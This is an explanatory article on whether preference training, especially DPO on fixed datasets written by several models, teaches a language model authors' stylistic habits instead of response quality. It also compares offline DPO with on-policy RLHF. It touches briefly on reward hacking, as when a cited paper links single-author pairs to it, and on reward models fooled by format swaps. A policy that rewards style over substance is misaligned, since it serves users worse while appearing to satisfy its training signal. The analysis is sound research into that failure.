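# Do language models exploit stylistic artefacts in fixed preference datasets?

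## Preference pairs, their authors and the two ways of training on them

Preference training comes late in making a language model, after pretraining on a very large body of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. The data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones and less likely to produce responses like the rejected ones. In many datasets language models wrote the responses, and the two responses in a pair often came from different models.

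Models differ in their writing habits, for instance in how they open a response or how much bold type they use. If most of the chosen responses come from one model and most of the rejected ones from another, a model in training could learn to tell the two apart by these habits alone and miss what made the chosen responses better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *More is Less* that this happens when training uses a fixed set of pairs from several models. People who hold this view often also think that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model trains on its own fresh responses, avoids the problem. Testing either idea requires being clear about what a pair is, who wrote it and how training uses it.

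### From a prompt to a labelled pair

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reprints a geometry problem from a collection of labelled pairs. The task is to find angle B of a triangle ABC inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14 degrees. Suppose two generators (models that write responses for a dataset) receive this prompt. Each writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it at random from a probability distribution, so a second run could give a different text. One response identifies angle C as a right angle and subtracts to get 76 degrees. The other mentions a right angle but incorrectly gives 90 degrees for angle B. A labeller marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The resulting dataset entry consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Training does not use the generators' names,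 so authorship can influence it only through the text.

Four labelling rules are in use, of which human choice is the oldest. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took responses from 17 models, two different models for each prompt, and asked three to five people to rate each pair on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better". They kept the three judgements that agreed best, threw out pairs on which even those three differed widely, and ended with just over 40,000 samples. People can also label responses that all come from one model. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a single model with 43 billion parameters wrote all four responses to each prompt, and people rated each response separately.

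Human labels are slow and expensive, so many datasets use a judge, a language model that rates or ranks the responses. The best-known example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. This produced 255,864 scored responses and about 340,000 pairs. To keep writing style from becoming a signal of quality, they included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style would appear at different levels of quality.

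That precaution controls who writes the responses but not who judges them, and in UltraFeedback GPT-4 did both. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond in a similar way. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), nine more recent AI judges ranked cover letters by different models, and a regression traced their preferences to measurable features of the writing. All nine penalised letters with more paragraphs, for example. The feature they rewarded most was similarity between the letter and the job advertisement, which a human recruiter might also value.

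A third option is to select responses with a reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to score any response. The dataset builder samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and takes a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used an in-house reward model this way for writing tasks, and human annotators for the pairs on following instructions. The sampled responses may come from one model or several, and Wang, Chen and colleagues built both kinds of dataset with the same selection rule.

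The cheapest way to label pairs is to always prefer the stronger model's response, without reading either one. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, made pairs in which GPT-4's response was always preferred to one from an older model, InstructGPT or ChatGPT. They justified this with win rates from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of head-to-head comparisons, where GPT-4 beat InstructGPT 95.3% of the time and ChatGPT 83.5% of the time. They also estimated that having GPT-4 annotate five million examples would cost about $150,000. If the benchmark's win rates carried over to the training prompts, the rule would mislabel roughly one in six pairs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses. More importantly for this question, the label depends only on which model wrote the response, so anything that reliably distinguishes GPT-4's prose from InstructGPT's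 also predicts the label, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

The rule is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained an open reasoning model on pairs for 200,000 prompts, with Qwen3 32B always writing the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The stated reason was that there were too few open reasoning models to fill a varied pool. The pipeline also removed chosen responses in which a model identified itself as another developer's product, but did not filter the rejected ones. A sentence such as "I am Qwen" could therefore survive mainly in rejected responses, a small artefact caused by the filter rather than by either model.

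### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

Both ways of training on pairs start from the same assumption about labels. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives every response a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and lets the labeller's choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

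The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

RLHF uses the pairs to fit a separate reward model $r_\phi$, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. It then trains the language model against that reward model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

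$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses drawn from the policy itself. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the objective by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring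 them and adjusting the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the loop and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

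where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. It is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains needs only the policy, the reference model and the pairs. The policy gives each response a score, its implicit reward, by having raised or lowered the response's probability since the start:

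$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The difference in the brackets is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, or log ratio for short. The DPO loss compares the two scores in each pair and averages over the $N$ pairs of the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta\big(x^{(i)},y_w^{(i)}\big) - s_\theta\big(x^{(i)},y_l^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

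The responses now come from the dataset, where the RLHF objective had $y\sim\pi_\theta$.

Invented numbers for the triangle pair illustrate how the loss is calculated. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting. The reference model gives the correct solution a log-probability of −120, and the policy, partway through training, gives it −115. The log ratio is 5 and the implicit reward is 0.5. The wrong solution has gone from −90 to −100, so its log ratio is −10 and its implicit reward is −1.0. The difference in reward is 1.5, so the loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(1.5) \approx -\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the difference is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The pair's effect on the parameters has also weakened, because it is proportional to $\sigma(\text{rejected reward} - \text{chosen reward})$, which has fallen from 0.5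 to about 0.18.

The log-probability of the correct solution may have risen by 5 because the policy improved at the subtraction, or because it raised the probability of one formatting marker in the solution from 0.5% to 75%, which accounts for the whole 5 by itself. The loss is 0.20 in both cases, so this arithmetic doesn't show which happened. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. This reduces the influence of length but doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the marker.

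### Three contrasts that tend to run together

When DPO is compared with RLHF, the two sides often differ in when the responses were written, who wrote them and where the reward comes from, as well as in the algorithm. A gap in results could come from any of these differences.

Offline training uses a dataset fixed before training begins, whereas on-policy training uses responses just sampled from the current policy. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw their main distinction by whether the training text comes from the learner or from elsewhere, and warn that this is not quite the same as the older distinction in reinforcement learning between a fixed dataset and continuing interaction. Self-generated data, sampled once from the starting policy and then fixed, falls between offline and on-policy training. It is on-policy at the first step and slightly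 less so at each later step.

A fixed dataset can have one author or seventeen. Datasets with several authors also differ in whether the same author always wins. In UltraFeedback, a model can win one comparison and lose the next, while in a dataset that prefers GPT-4's responses to InstructGPT's, GPT-4 always wins.

DPO keeps the reward implicit in the policy, while RLHF puts it in a separate model. That model still learns from pairs of responses written by people or other models. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on UltraFeedback and other public datasets, then ran PPO against it. Their policy trained on its own responses, but the model that scored them had learned what is good from other models' text.

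| Set-up | Who writes the policy's training responses | When | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it | the starting model | before training | implicit |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | four models per prompt, from 17 | before training | implicit |
| DPO on the pairs of Xu and colleagues | two models, the same one always winning | before training | implicit |
| DPO on freshly sampled pairs | the current policy | during training | implicit |
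| PPO against UltraRM | the current policy | during training | separate model, fitted to other models' text |

An experiment that sets the second row against the last changes every column at once.

### Models leave marks in their text

This matters because text from different models can be told apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier to identify the source model, using 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

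Sun and colleagues then altered the text to find where the marks lie. Much of the signal is in the choice of words. A classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy with punctuation and formatting removed and the words in random order. When they replaced all the wording with a placeholder and kept only formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, accuracy was 73.1%. They also had another language model rewrite the responses and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but fell to 58.1% when the responses were summarised in a single paragraph. So some of the marks lie in what a model includes and how much detail it gives, and detail can be part of the quality of an answer.

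Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. The classifier scored 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% for guessing, though it reached 83.4% between the smallest and the largest. Pairs from two sizes of one family, as in Olmo 3, therefore have weaker marks of authorship than pairs from rival companies, but not negligible ones. When the classifier had to separate responses that a single model produced under different sampling settings, it never scored above 59.6%, against 50% for chance, so pairs from one model contain almost no marks of authorship to detect.

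Those models date from 2024, but newer models still leave recognisable marks, despite reports that AI writing is growing more uniform. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked recent models to say which laboratory's model had produced a text, without giving them a list of candidates or training them for the task. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other laboratories the best detector reached only 35%, and hardly any detector could name the exact model. The low figures are weaker evidence of uniformity than they seem, because a detector working without examples can only recognise styles it already knows. Preference training is closer to the design of Sun and colleagues, because it supplies thousands of labelled examples from the same few authors.

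Some convergence is real, however. Desai and colleagues found that detectors took nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, which fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. Sun and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose by fine-tuning two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which cut a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they trained copies of one base model on responses from two different models, a classifier could separate the copies 98.9% of the time. Models clearly pick up habits from their training text. But these results come from imitating complete responses, and they do not show that learning from comparisons passes habits on in the same way.

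The marks do not always generalise. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites recent findings that a classifier can fail to recognise the same models in another language. These findings are compatible with the 91.8% for Chinese, where the classifier had learned from translated text.

### The account as four claims

The account is easier to test in pieces:

1. Generators leave recognisable marks in their responses.
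2. In preference datasets, those marks predict which response carries the chosen label.
3. Offline training on such data teaches the policy the marks, at the expense of the quality that the labels should convey.
4. On-policy RLHF does not do this.

There is already strong evidence that generators leave recognisable marks in their text, but whether those marks predict the preference label depends on the dataset. They must when a fixed rule assigns the labels, but in a pool like UltraFeedback's they may predict it only weakly or not at all. Human labelling guarantees neither outcome. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits preference data on descriptions of emotion, where each pair comes from two different generators. A simple classifier given only the generators' names scored 65.5 out of 100 at predicting the preferred description, while a fine-tuned language model that read the text scored 66.5.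 Length alone gave 56.1, and the names-only classifier fell to 47.3 when the names were shuffled. Some generators may describe emotions better than others, so these results don't show that the labels are wrong.

To support the claim about offline training, an experiment has to show both that quality suffered and that the generator's habits were the reason. Evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence of both, but a policy might pick up a generator's habits and still improve in quality. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests more reliably after training on self-generated pairs than on pairs with other models' responses. This result bears more directly on the first point than on the second. The claim about RLHF is comparative, and any test of it has to account for a reward model that may have learned from the same pairs.

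### When a habit is an artefact

The account must also distinguish style from quality. Curci and colleagues divide the features of a response into those that the policy should learn to prefer, such as correctness and safety, and spurious ones that should not affect its preferences, such as length and formatting. Ideally, no spurious feature would predict the label better than chance. They measure how far a dataset falls short of this ideal by the propensity gap, which is how much more often the chosen response's author shows a feature than the rejected response's author does. An artefact is therefore a feature that predicts the chosen label but is not part of the quality that the label should track. An author's habit can predict the label without being an artefact. For example, the stronger model may check its arithmetic more often, and the policy should learn that habit.

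Answer format is a hard case because whether it is an artefact depends on the prompt. The triangle problem comes from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In all of the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, written `\boxed{}`, and the rejected one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of a leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. For a prompt that asks only for an angle, the box is plainly an artefact. But many mathematics prompts ask for a box, often because a program will look for the answer there, and using one is then part of following the instruction.

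Curci and colleagues reply that a marker required by the task will appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so a marker that separates them must be tracking the generator. This holds only if both generators follow the formatting instructions. Weak models often don't, and when only the stronger model does, the marker identifies the generator but is also a legitimate reason to prefer the response. A classifier given only the responses cannot determine whether the marker was required, so one has to check the prompt.

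## Theory: how a style difference becomes part of the trained policy

An author's stylistic habit can distort training only if it predicts the label and relying on it lowers the loss. Curci and colleagues calculate how well a habit predicts the label, given who wrote the pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues calculate how much weight DPO then gives that habit (*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, 2026).

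### One fixed pair of authors

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bold heading. Suppose one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. Let $p_w$ be the share of the chosen author's responses that have a heading, and $p_l$ the share of the rejected author's. To predict the label from headings alone, pick the response that has one, and toss a coin if both or neither do. The accuracy of this rule is

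$$\mathrm{Acc} = P(\text{only } y_w \text{ has it}) + \tfrac12\,P(\text{both or neither have it})$$

Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently. The first probability is then $p_w(1-p_l)$ and the second is $p_w p_l + (1-p_w)(1-p_l)$. The products cancel, which leaves $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_w - p_l)$. If the rejected author uses headings more often, the better rule is to pick the response without one, so the general result, their Proposition 1, is

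$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_w - p_l|$$

With $p_w = 0.8$ and $p_l = 0.3$, only the chosen response has a heading in 56% of pairs, only the rejected one does in 6%, and both or neither have one in the other 38%. The rule is right in the 56% and in half of the 38%, which is 75% of all pairs.

The proof doesn't need to assume that the two responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt are not really independent, since a request for a structured report will lead both models to use headings. The accuracy always equals one half plus half the difference between the 56% and the 6%, and that difference is $p_w - p_l$ however the two responses are related.

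The feature need not be simple. It could be whether a trained classifier attributes the text to the model that wrote the chosen responses. If Sun and colleagues' classifier makes errors equally often on the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, then in any dataset that always prefers the larger model, the shares of chosen and rejected responses with this feature are 0.834 and 0.166. The feature therefore predicts the label 83.4% of the time.

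### Habits that change with the prompt

An average over the whole dataset can hide a large style difference between the two authors. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are chat. The chosen author uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the rejected author does the reverse. The propensity gap is +0.6 in mathematics and −0.6 in chat. Overall, both authors use headings half the time, so the gap is zero and any single rule about headings has an accuracy of 0.5.

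However, the preferred response is the one with a heading in 80% of mathematics pairs and the one without a heading in 80% of chat pairs. A language model conditions on the prompt, so it can learn both patterns. Curci and colleagues prove the formula for any subset of prompts and conclude that cancellation across domains offers no protection. An audit that counts headings over the whole dataset would therefore miss the problem.

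### Pools of authors

When the authors vary from pair to pair, the average gap takes the place of the fixed one. This is Proposition 2:

$$\overline{\mathrm{Acc}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[p^{(i)}_w - p^{(i)}_l\big]\Big|$$

Here $p^{(i)}_w$ and $p^{(i)}_l$ are the rates for the two models that wrote pair $i$. If the gap is +0.5 in half the pairs and −0.3 in the other half, the average gap is 0.1 and the accuracy is 0.55. The first half alone would give an accuracy of 0.75, and the second half alone 0.65. In the mixture, the first half pushes the policy towards headings and the second pushes it away.

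The average gap is zero if the labeller responds only to quality and headings are unrelated to quality across the pool. Neither condition is safe to assume. AI judges also respond to style, and even a judge that responds only to quality leaves a gap if stronger models use headings more often. Suppose strong models use headings in 70% of responses and weak models in 40%, every pair has one response from each kind of model, and the strong model's response wins 80% of the time. The average gap is then 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18, and headings predict the label with 59% accuracy although the judge ignored them. Adding more models of the same two kinds does not change the gap. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this remaining gap and leave it to future work.

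A pool of models also protects less than the formula suggests if its members have fixed roles. Suppose model A always beats B, and C always beats D. Differences in heading use may average out across the two pairs, but whether a response reads like A or C still predicts the label just as well. That link breaks when the same models win some comparisons and lose others. In the judge-free pool that Curci and colleagues built, only the middle tier of models does both, while the top tier always wins and the bottom tier always loses.

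Proposition 2 also leaves out any correlation between style and quality within one author's work, which matters for self-generated data. The formula uses each author's average habits, so the gap is zero by definition when one model writes both responses. But if that model's longer answers are more often correct, a judge who looks only at correctness will tend to choose the longer answer, and length will still predict the label.

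Curci and colleagues prove that a shortcut exists in the data, though they describe their theory as proof that a single pair of authors increases reward hacking. The propositions contain no policy and no loss, so they don't show whether a policy learns the shortcut in training. The paper's training runs test this only indirectly.

### How DPO puts weight on a feature

Moya and colleagues study a policy simple enough to solve by hand. It is log-linear, meaning that

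$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. Training can change the weights but not the features. A real language model can also change its features, so the results carry over to it as a guide and not as a guarantee. The list has two parts: causal features $\phi_c$, which determine quality, and spurious features $\phi_s$, which do not. Because the features may depend on the prompt, "a heading in a mathematics answer" can be one of them, and the effect of domains carries over.

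Write $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the change in weights since the start of training, and $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ for the difference between the two responses. The difference in implicit reward is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and DPO amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

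At the start, $\tilde\theta = 0$ and the factor in front of $\Delta\phi$ is one half for every pair. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. The entry in $\mu$ for a feature that is either present or absent is its propensity gap. If headings have a gap of 0.5, for example, the heading feature gains weight from the first update.

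*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar gradient argument for recommender systems and concludes that the weight on a spurious feature grows in proportion to the number of training steps. This can hold only early in training, because each pair's gradient shrinks as its reward margin grows, and the model's other features can take over predicting the label.

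To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$, which is off by less than 0.02 when $z$ lies between −1 and 1. The gradient becomes $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu + \tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta$, with $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$, and it is zero when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

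The diagonal of $\Sigma$ measures how much paired responses differ on each feature, and the other entries measure whether differences in one feature accompany differences in another. Apart from the factor $2/\beta$, the equation for the weights is that of ordinary linear regression, with the label as the outcome and the feature differences as predictors. A feature's weight reflects what it adds to the prediction after accounting for the other features. The choice of $\beta$ scales all the weights together, so it cannot change the weight of style relative to quality.

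With one causal and one spurious feature, the weight on style works out as

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues identify two channels in the general version of this formula. The term with $\mu_s$ is mean bias, in which the style gains weight because chosen responses show it more often. The term with $\mu_c$ is correlation leakage, in which the weights on style and quality affect each other because differences in style accompany differences in quality.

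The leakage term has a minus sign, so a positive correlation between quality and style lowers the style weight, although the name suggests that weight spills over from quality into style. For example, if $\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$, $\Sigma_{sc} = 0.5$, $\mu_c = 0.4$ and $\mu_s = 0$, the style weight is about $-0.53/\beta$, and the policy learns to avoid a style that tends to accompany quality. When both $\mu_s$ and the correlation are positive, as one would expect of length or careful formatting, $\mu_s$ raises the style weight and the correlation lowers it.

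### What "generically" leaves out

Their Theorem 4.1 states that if $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, then the style weight is generically nonzero too. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ drawn at random from a continuous range would be an exception with probability zero.

The exceptions are easy to find by setting $\tilde\theta_s = 0$ in the equation for the optimum. The causal part gives $\tilde\theta_c = \tfrac2\beta\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c$, and the spurious part then requires

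$$\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

The right-hand side is the style difference that one would predict from the quality difference alone. If the actual style difference is no larger or smaller than that, style adds nothing and gets no weight. Take

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and $\mu = (0.4,\,0.2)$, with quality first. Quality predicts a style difference of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is what the data has. The weights are $(0.8/\beta,\ 0)$. Mean bias and leakage are both present, and they cancel exactly. With $\mu = (0.4,\,0.4)$ the style difference is twice what quality predicts, and the weights become about $(0.53/\beta,\ 0.53/\beta)$. Style now counts as much as quality, and the weight on quality has fallen by a third.

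### Labels that depend on quality alone

In real datasets, a labelling rule determines $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, rather than chance, and some rules produce the exception. Suppose the difference in style between two responses is half their difference in quality plus unrelated noise, and the labeller judges only quality. If the chosen response leads on average by 0.4 in quality, it leads on average by 0.2 in style. This is the first example above, where the style weight is zero.

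The same holds whenever the average style difference is proportional to the quality difference, however noisy or strict the labeller is. Without the straight-line approximation, the requirement is instead that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a score that is a weighted sum of the causal features. The exact DPO optimum then gives style no weight, whatever the relation between style and quality.

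This is a difficulty for the theorem, because Moya and colleagues assume that changing a response's style without changing its quality leaves people's preferences unchanged. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) assume outright that preference depends only on the core features, their new name for the causal ones. The word "generically" in the theorem therefore excludes much of the case that these assumptions describe.

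The simulations fit this reading. Moya and colleagues trained log-linear models under three arrangements. In the first, there was no labeller, and feature differences were drawn from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean. The learned style weights matched the formula. In the second, the simulated labeller responded to style directly, and the weights matched after a correction for large margins. In the third, the labeller responded only to causal features, and the style weight rose, then drifted down, and ended above the predicted value. Moya and colleagues attribute this mismatch to margins too large for the linear approximation, but unfinished training could produce the same curve. In the example with $\mu = (0.4,\,0.2)$, gradient descent on the linearised loss first builds up a style weight, which at its peak is about 31% of the weight on quality, and then removes it.

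So a policy can learn style from flawless labels if training stops early, and an explicit penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression with labels that depend only on the core feature. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still tracks the original label. Without a penalty, the expected reliance is zero. With a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each weight, the model does rely on the spurious feature, because spreading a prediction over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. In the running example, adding a penalty of 0.5 to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ changes the weights from $(0.8/\beta,\ 0)$ to $(0.5/\beta,\ 0.1/\beta)$.

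Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where this reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning a model for accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore not remove the reliance, and could favour it.

A more serious difficulty is that the policy may measure quality poorly. A subtle error in a proof, for example, is harder to detect than a heading. Suppose the labeller is still perfect, but the policy's quality feature is true quality plus noise of equal variance. This doubles $\Sigma_{cc}$ to 2 and changes nothing else. Quality as the policy measures it now predicts a style difference of only 0.1, but the difference in the data is still 0.2. The weights become about $(0.34/\beta,\ 0.23/\beta)$. Style gets two thirds as much weight as quality because it carries information about true quality that the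 noisy feature lacks. This seems to me the most realistic way for the exception to fail in a language model, and better labels would not prevent it.

### Labels that depend on the author

When authorship decides the label, nothing ties the style difference to the quality difference. The chosen author's habits appear in the chosen response whether that particular response is good or bad. Suppose that, within each author's work, style is unrelated to quality. Then $\Sigma_{sc}$ is simply $\mu_s\mu_c$, and the condition for a zero style weight becomes

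$$\mu_s = \mu_s\,\frac{\mu_c^2}{\Sigma_{cc}}$$

The fraction is below 1 whenever the quality lead varies from pair to pair, so the condition holds only if $\mu_s = 0$. The trained policy therefore reflects any average difference in habit between the two authors.

In the heading example, the shares 0.8 and 0.3 give $\mu_s = 0.5$ and $\Sigma_{ss} = 0.62$, the proportion of pairs in which only one response has a heading. With $\mu_c = 0.4$ and $\Sigma_{cc} = 1$ for quality, as before, the weights are about $0.51/\beta$ for quality and $1.45/\beta$ for headings. A response with a heading would outscore one without unless the plain response were better by nearly three units of quality, where one unit is the typical difference within a pair.

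These margins are too large for the straight-line approximation, but this case also has an exact solution if quality differences follow a bell curve. The exact weights are about $0.95/\beta$ on quality and $2.23/\beta$ on headings, so headings still have the larger weight. In the approximation, adding headings to the model cuts the weight on quality from $0.8/\beta$ to $0.51/\beta$, which fits the account that the policy learns style at the expense of quality. In the exact solution, however, the weight on quality is about $0.95/\beta$ with or without headings, so the policy learns the habit in addition to quality.

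Learning to favour headings can still slow the policy's learning about quality. Once the policy has learned the full weight on headings, the gradient from a pair of equal quality in which only the chosen response has a heading is scaled by about 0.10, down from 0.5 at the start. Such pairs make up 56% of the data, and the policy now learns much less about quality from them. If training stops before the optimum, the policy may therefore have learned the heading habit well but quality poorly.

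### Why more pairs do not help

The optimal weights depend on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which describe how the pairs came about, and not on the number of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same authors under the same labelling rule therefore gives a more precise estimate of the same weights.

Moya and colleagues make this exact by splitting the policy's shortfall in deployment into two parts. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that weights $\theta$ assign to the correct preferences in deployment. Let $\theta_Q^\star$ be the best weights for deployment, $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\hat\theta$ the weights from $n$ pairs. Then

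$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The estimation term shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The shift term does not contain $n$.

How much harm the shift does depends on what happens to the correlation between style and quality. In the example with $\mu = (0.4,\,0.4)$, the average reward margin between better and worse responses is about 0.43 on the training distribution, and half of that comes from style. The margin falls to 0.21 if style stops predicting quality in deployment, and to zero if the relation reverses. If the correlation stays the same, relying on style does no harm by this measure. However, the margin only measures how well the policy ranks existing pairs.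 A deployed policy writes its own responses, and a positive weight on headings makes it produce more headings even if the correlation never changes.

In one simulation, Moya and colleagues trained linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs and reversed the style features at test time. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose with more data, while accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below chance. The labels depended on causal features alone, so the optimal unrestricted model should have given style no weight. Either the simulation's cap and small penalty on the weights kept the models using style, or the style features carried information about the label that the causal features lacked.

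The explanation is clearer in their test with a small neural network, where accuracy on reversed pairs stayed near 25% from 2,000 to 128,000 training pairs. One spurious feature tracked true quality with very little noise, while the causal features tracked it with a great deal. The spurious feature therefore predicted quality more reliably in training, and each additional pair was further evidence for relying on it.

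Changing the weights requires different pairs. Authors can switch between writing winning and losing responses, so that each habit appears equally often on both sides. Alternatively, the dataset can include randomly labelled pairs of equal quality but different style, as in the tie training that Moya and colleagues propose.

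## Theory: what on-policy sampling and a separate reward model change

RLHF trains the policy on its own responses instead of the dataset's, but this alone does not change which habits training rewards. In the heading example, a separate reward model with the same features would minimise the same logistic loss on the same pairs, so it would give 0.95 points for each unit of quality and 2.23 for a heading. The best policy for that reward therefore has weights of $0.95/\beta$ and $2.23/\beta$, the same as under DPO.

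Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They show that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, the policy class contains the optimum, and training finds it. They also use information theory to argue that a reward model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and that sampling from the policy adds none.

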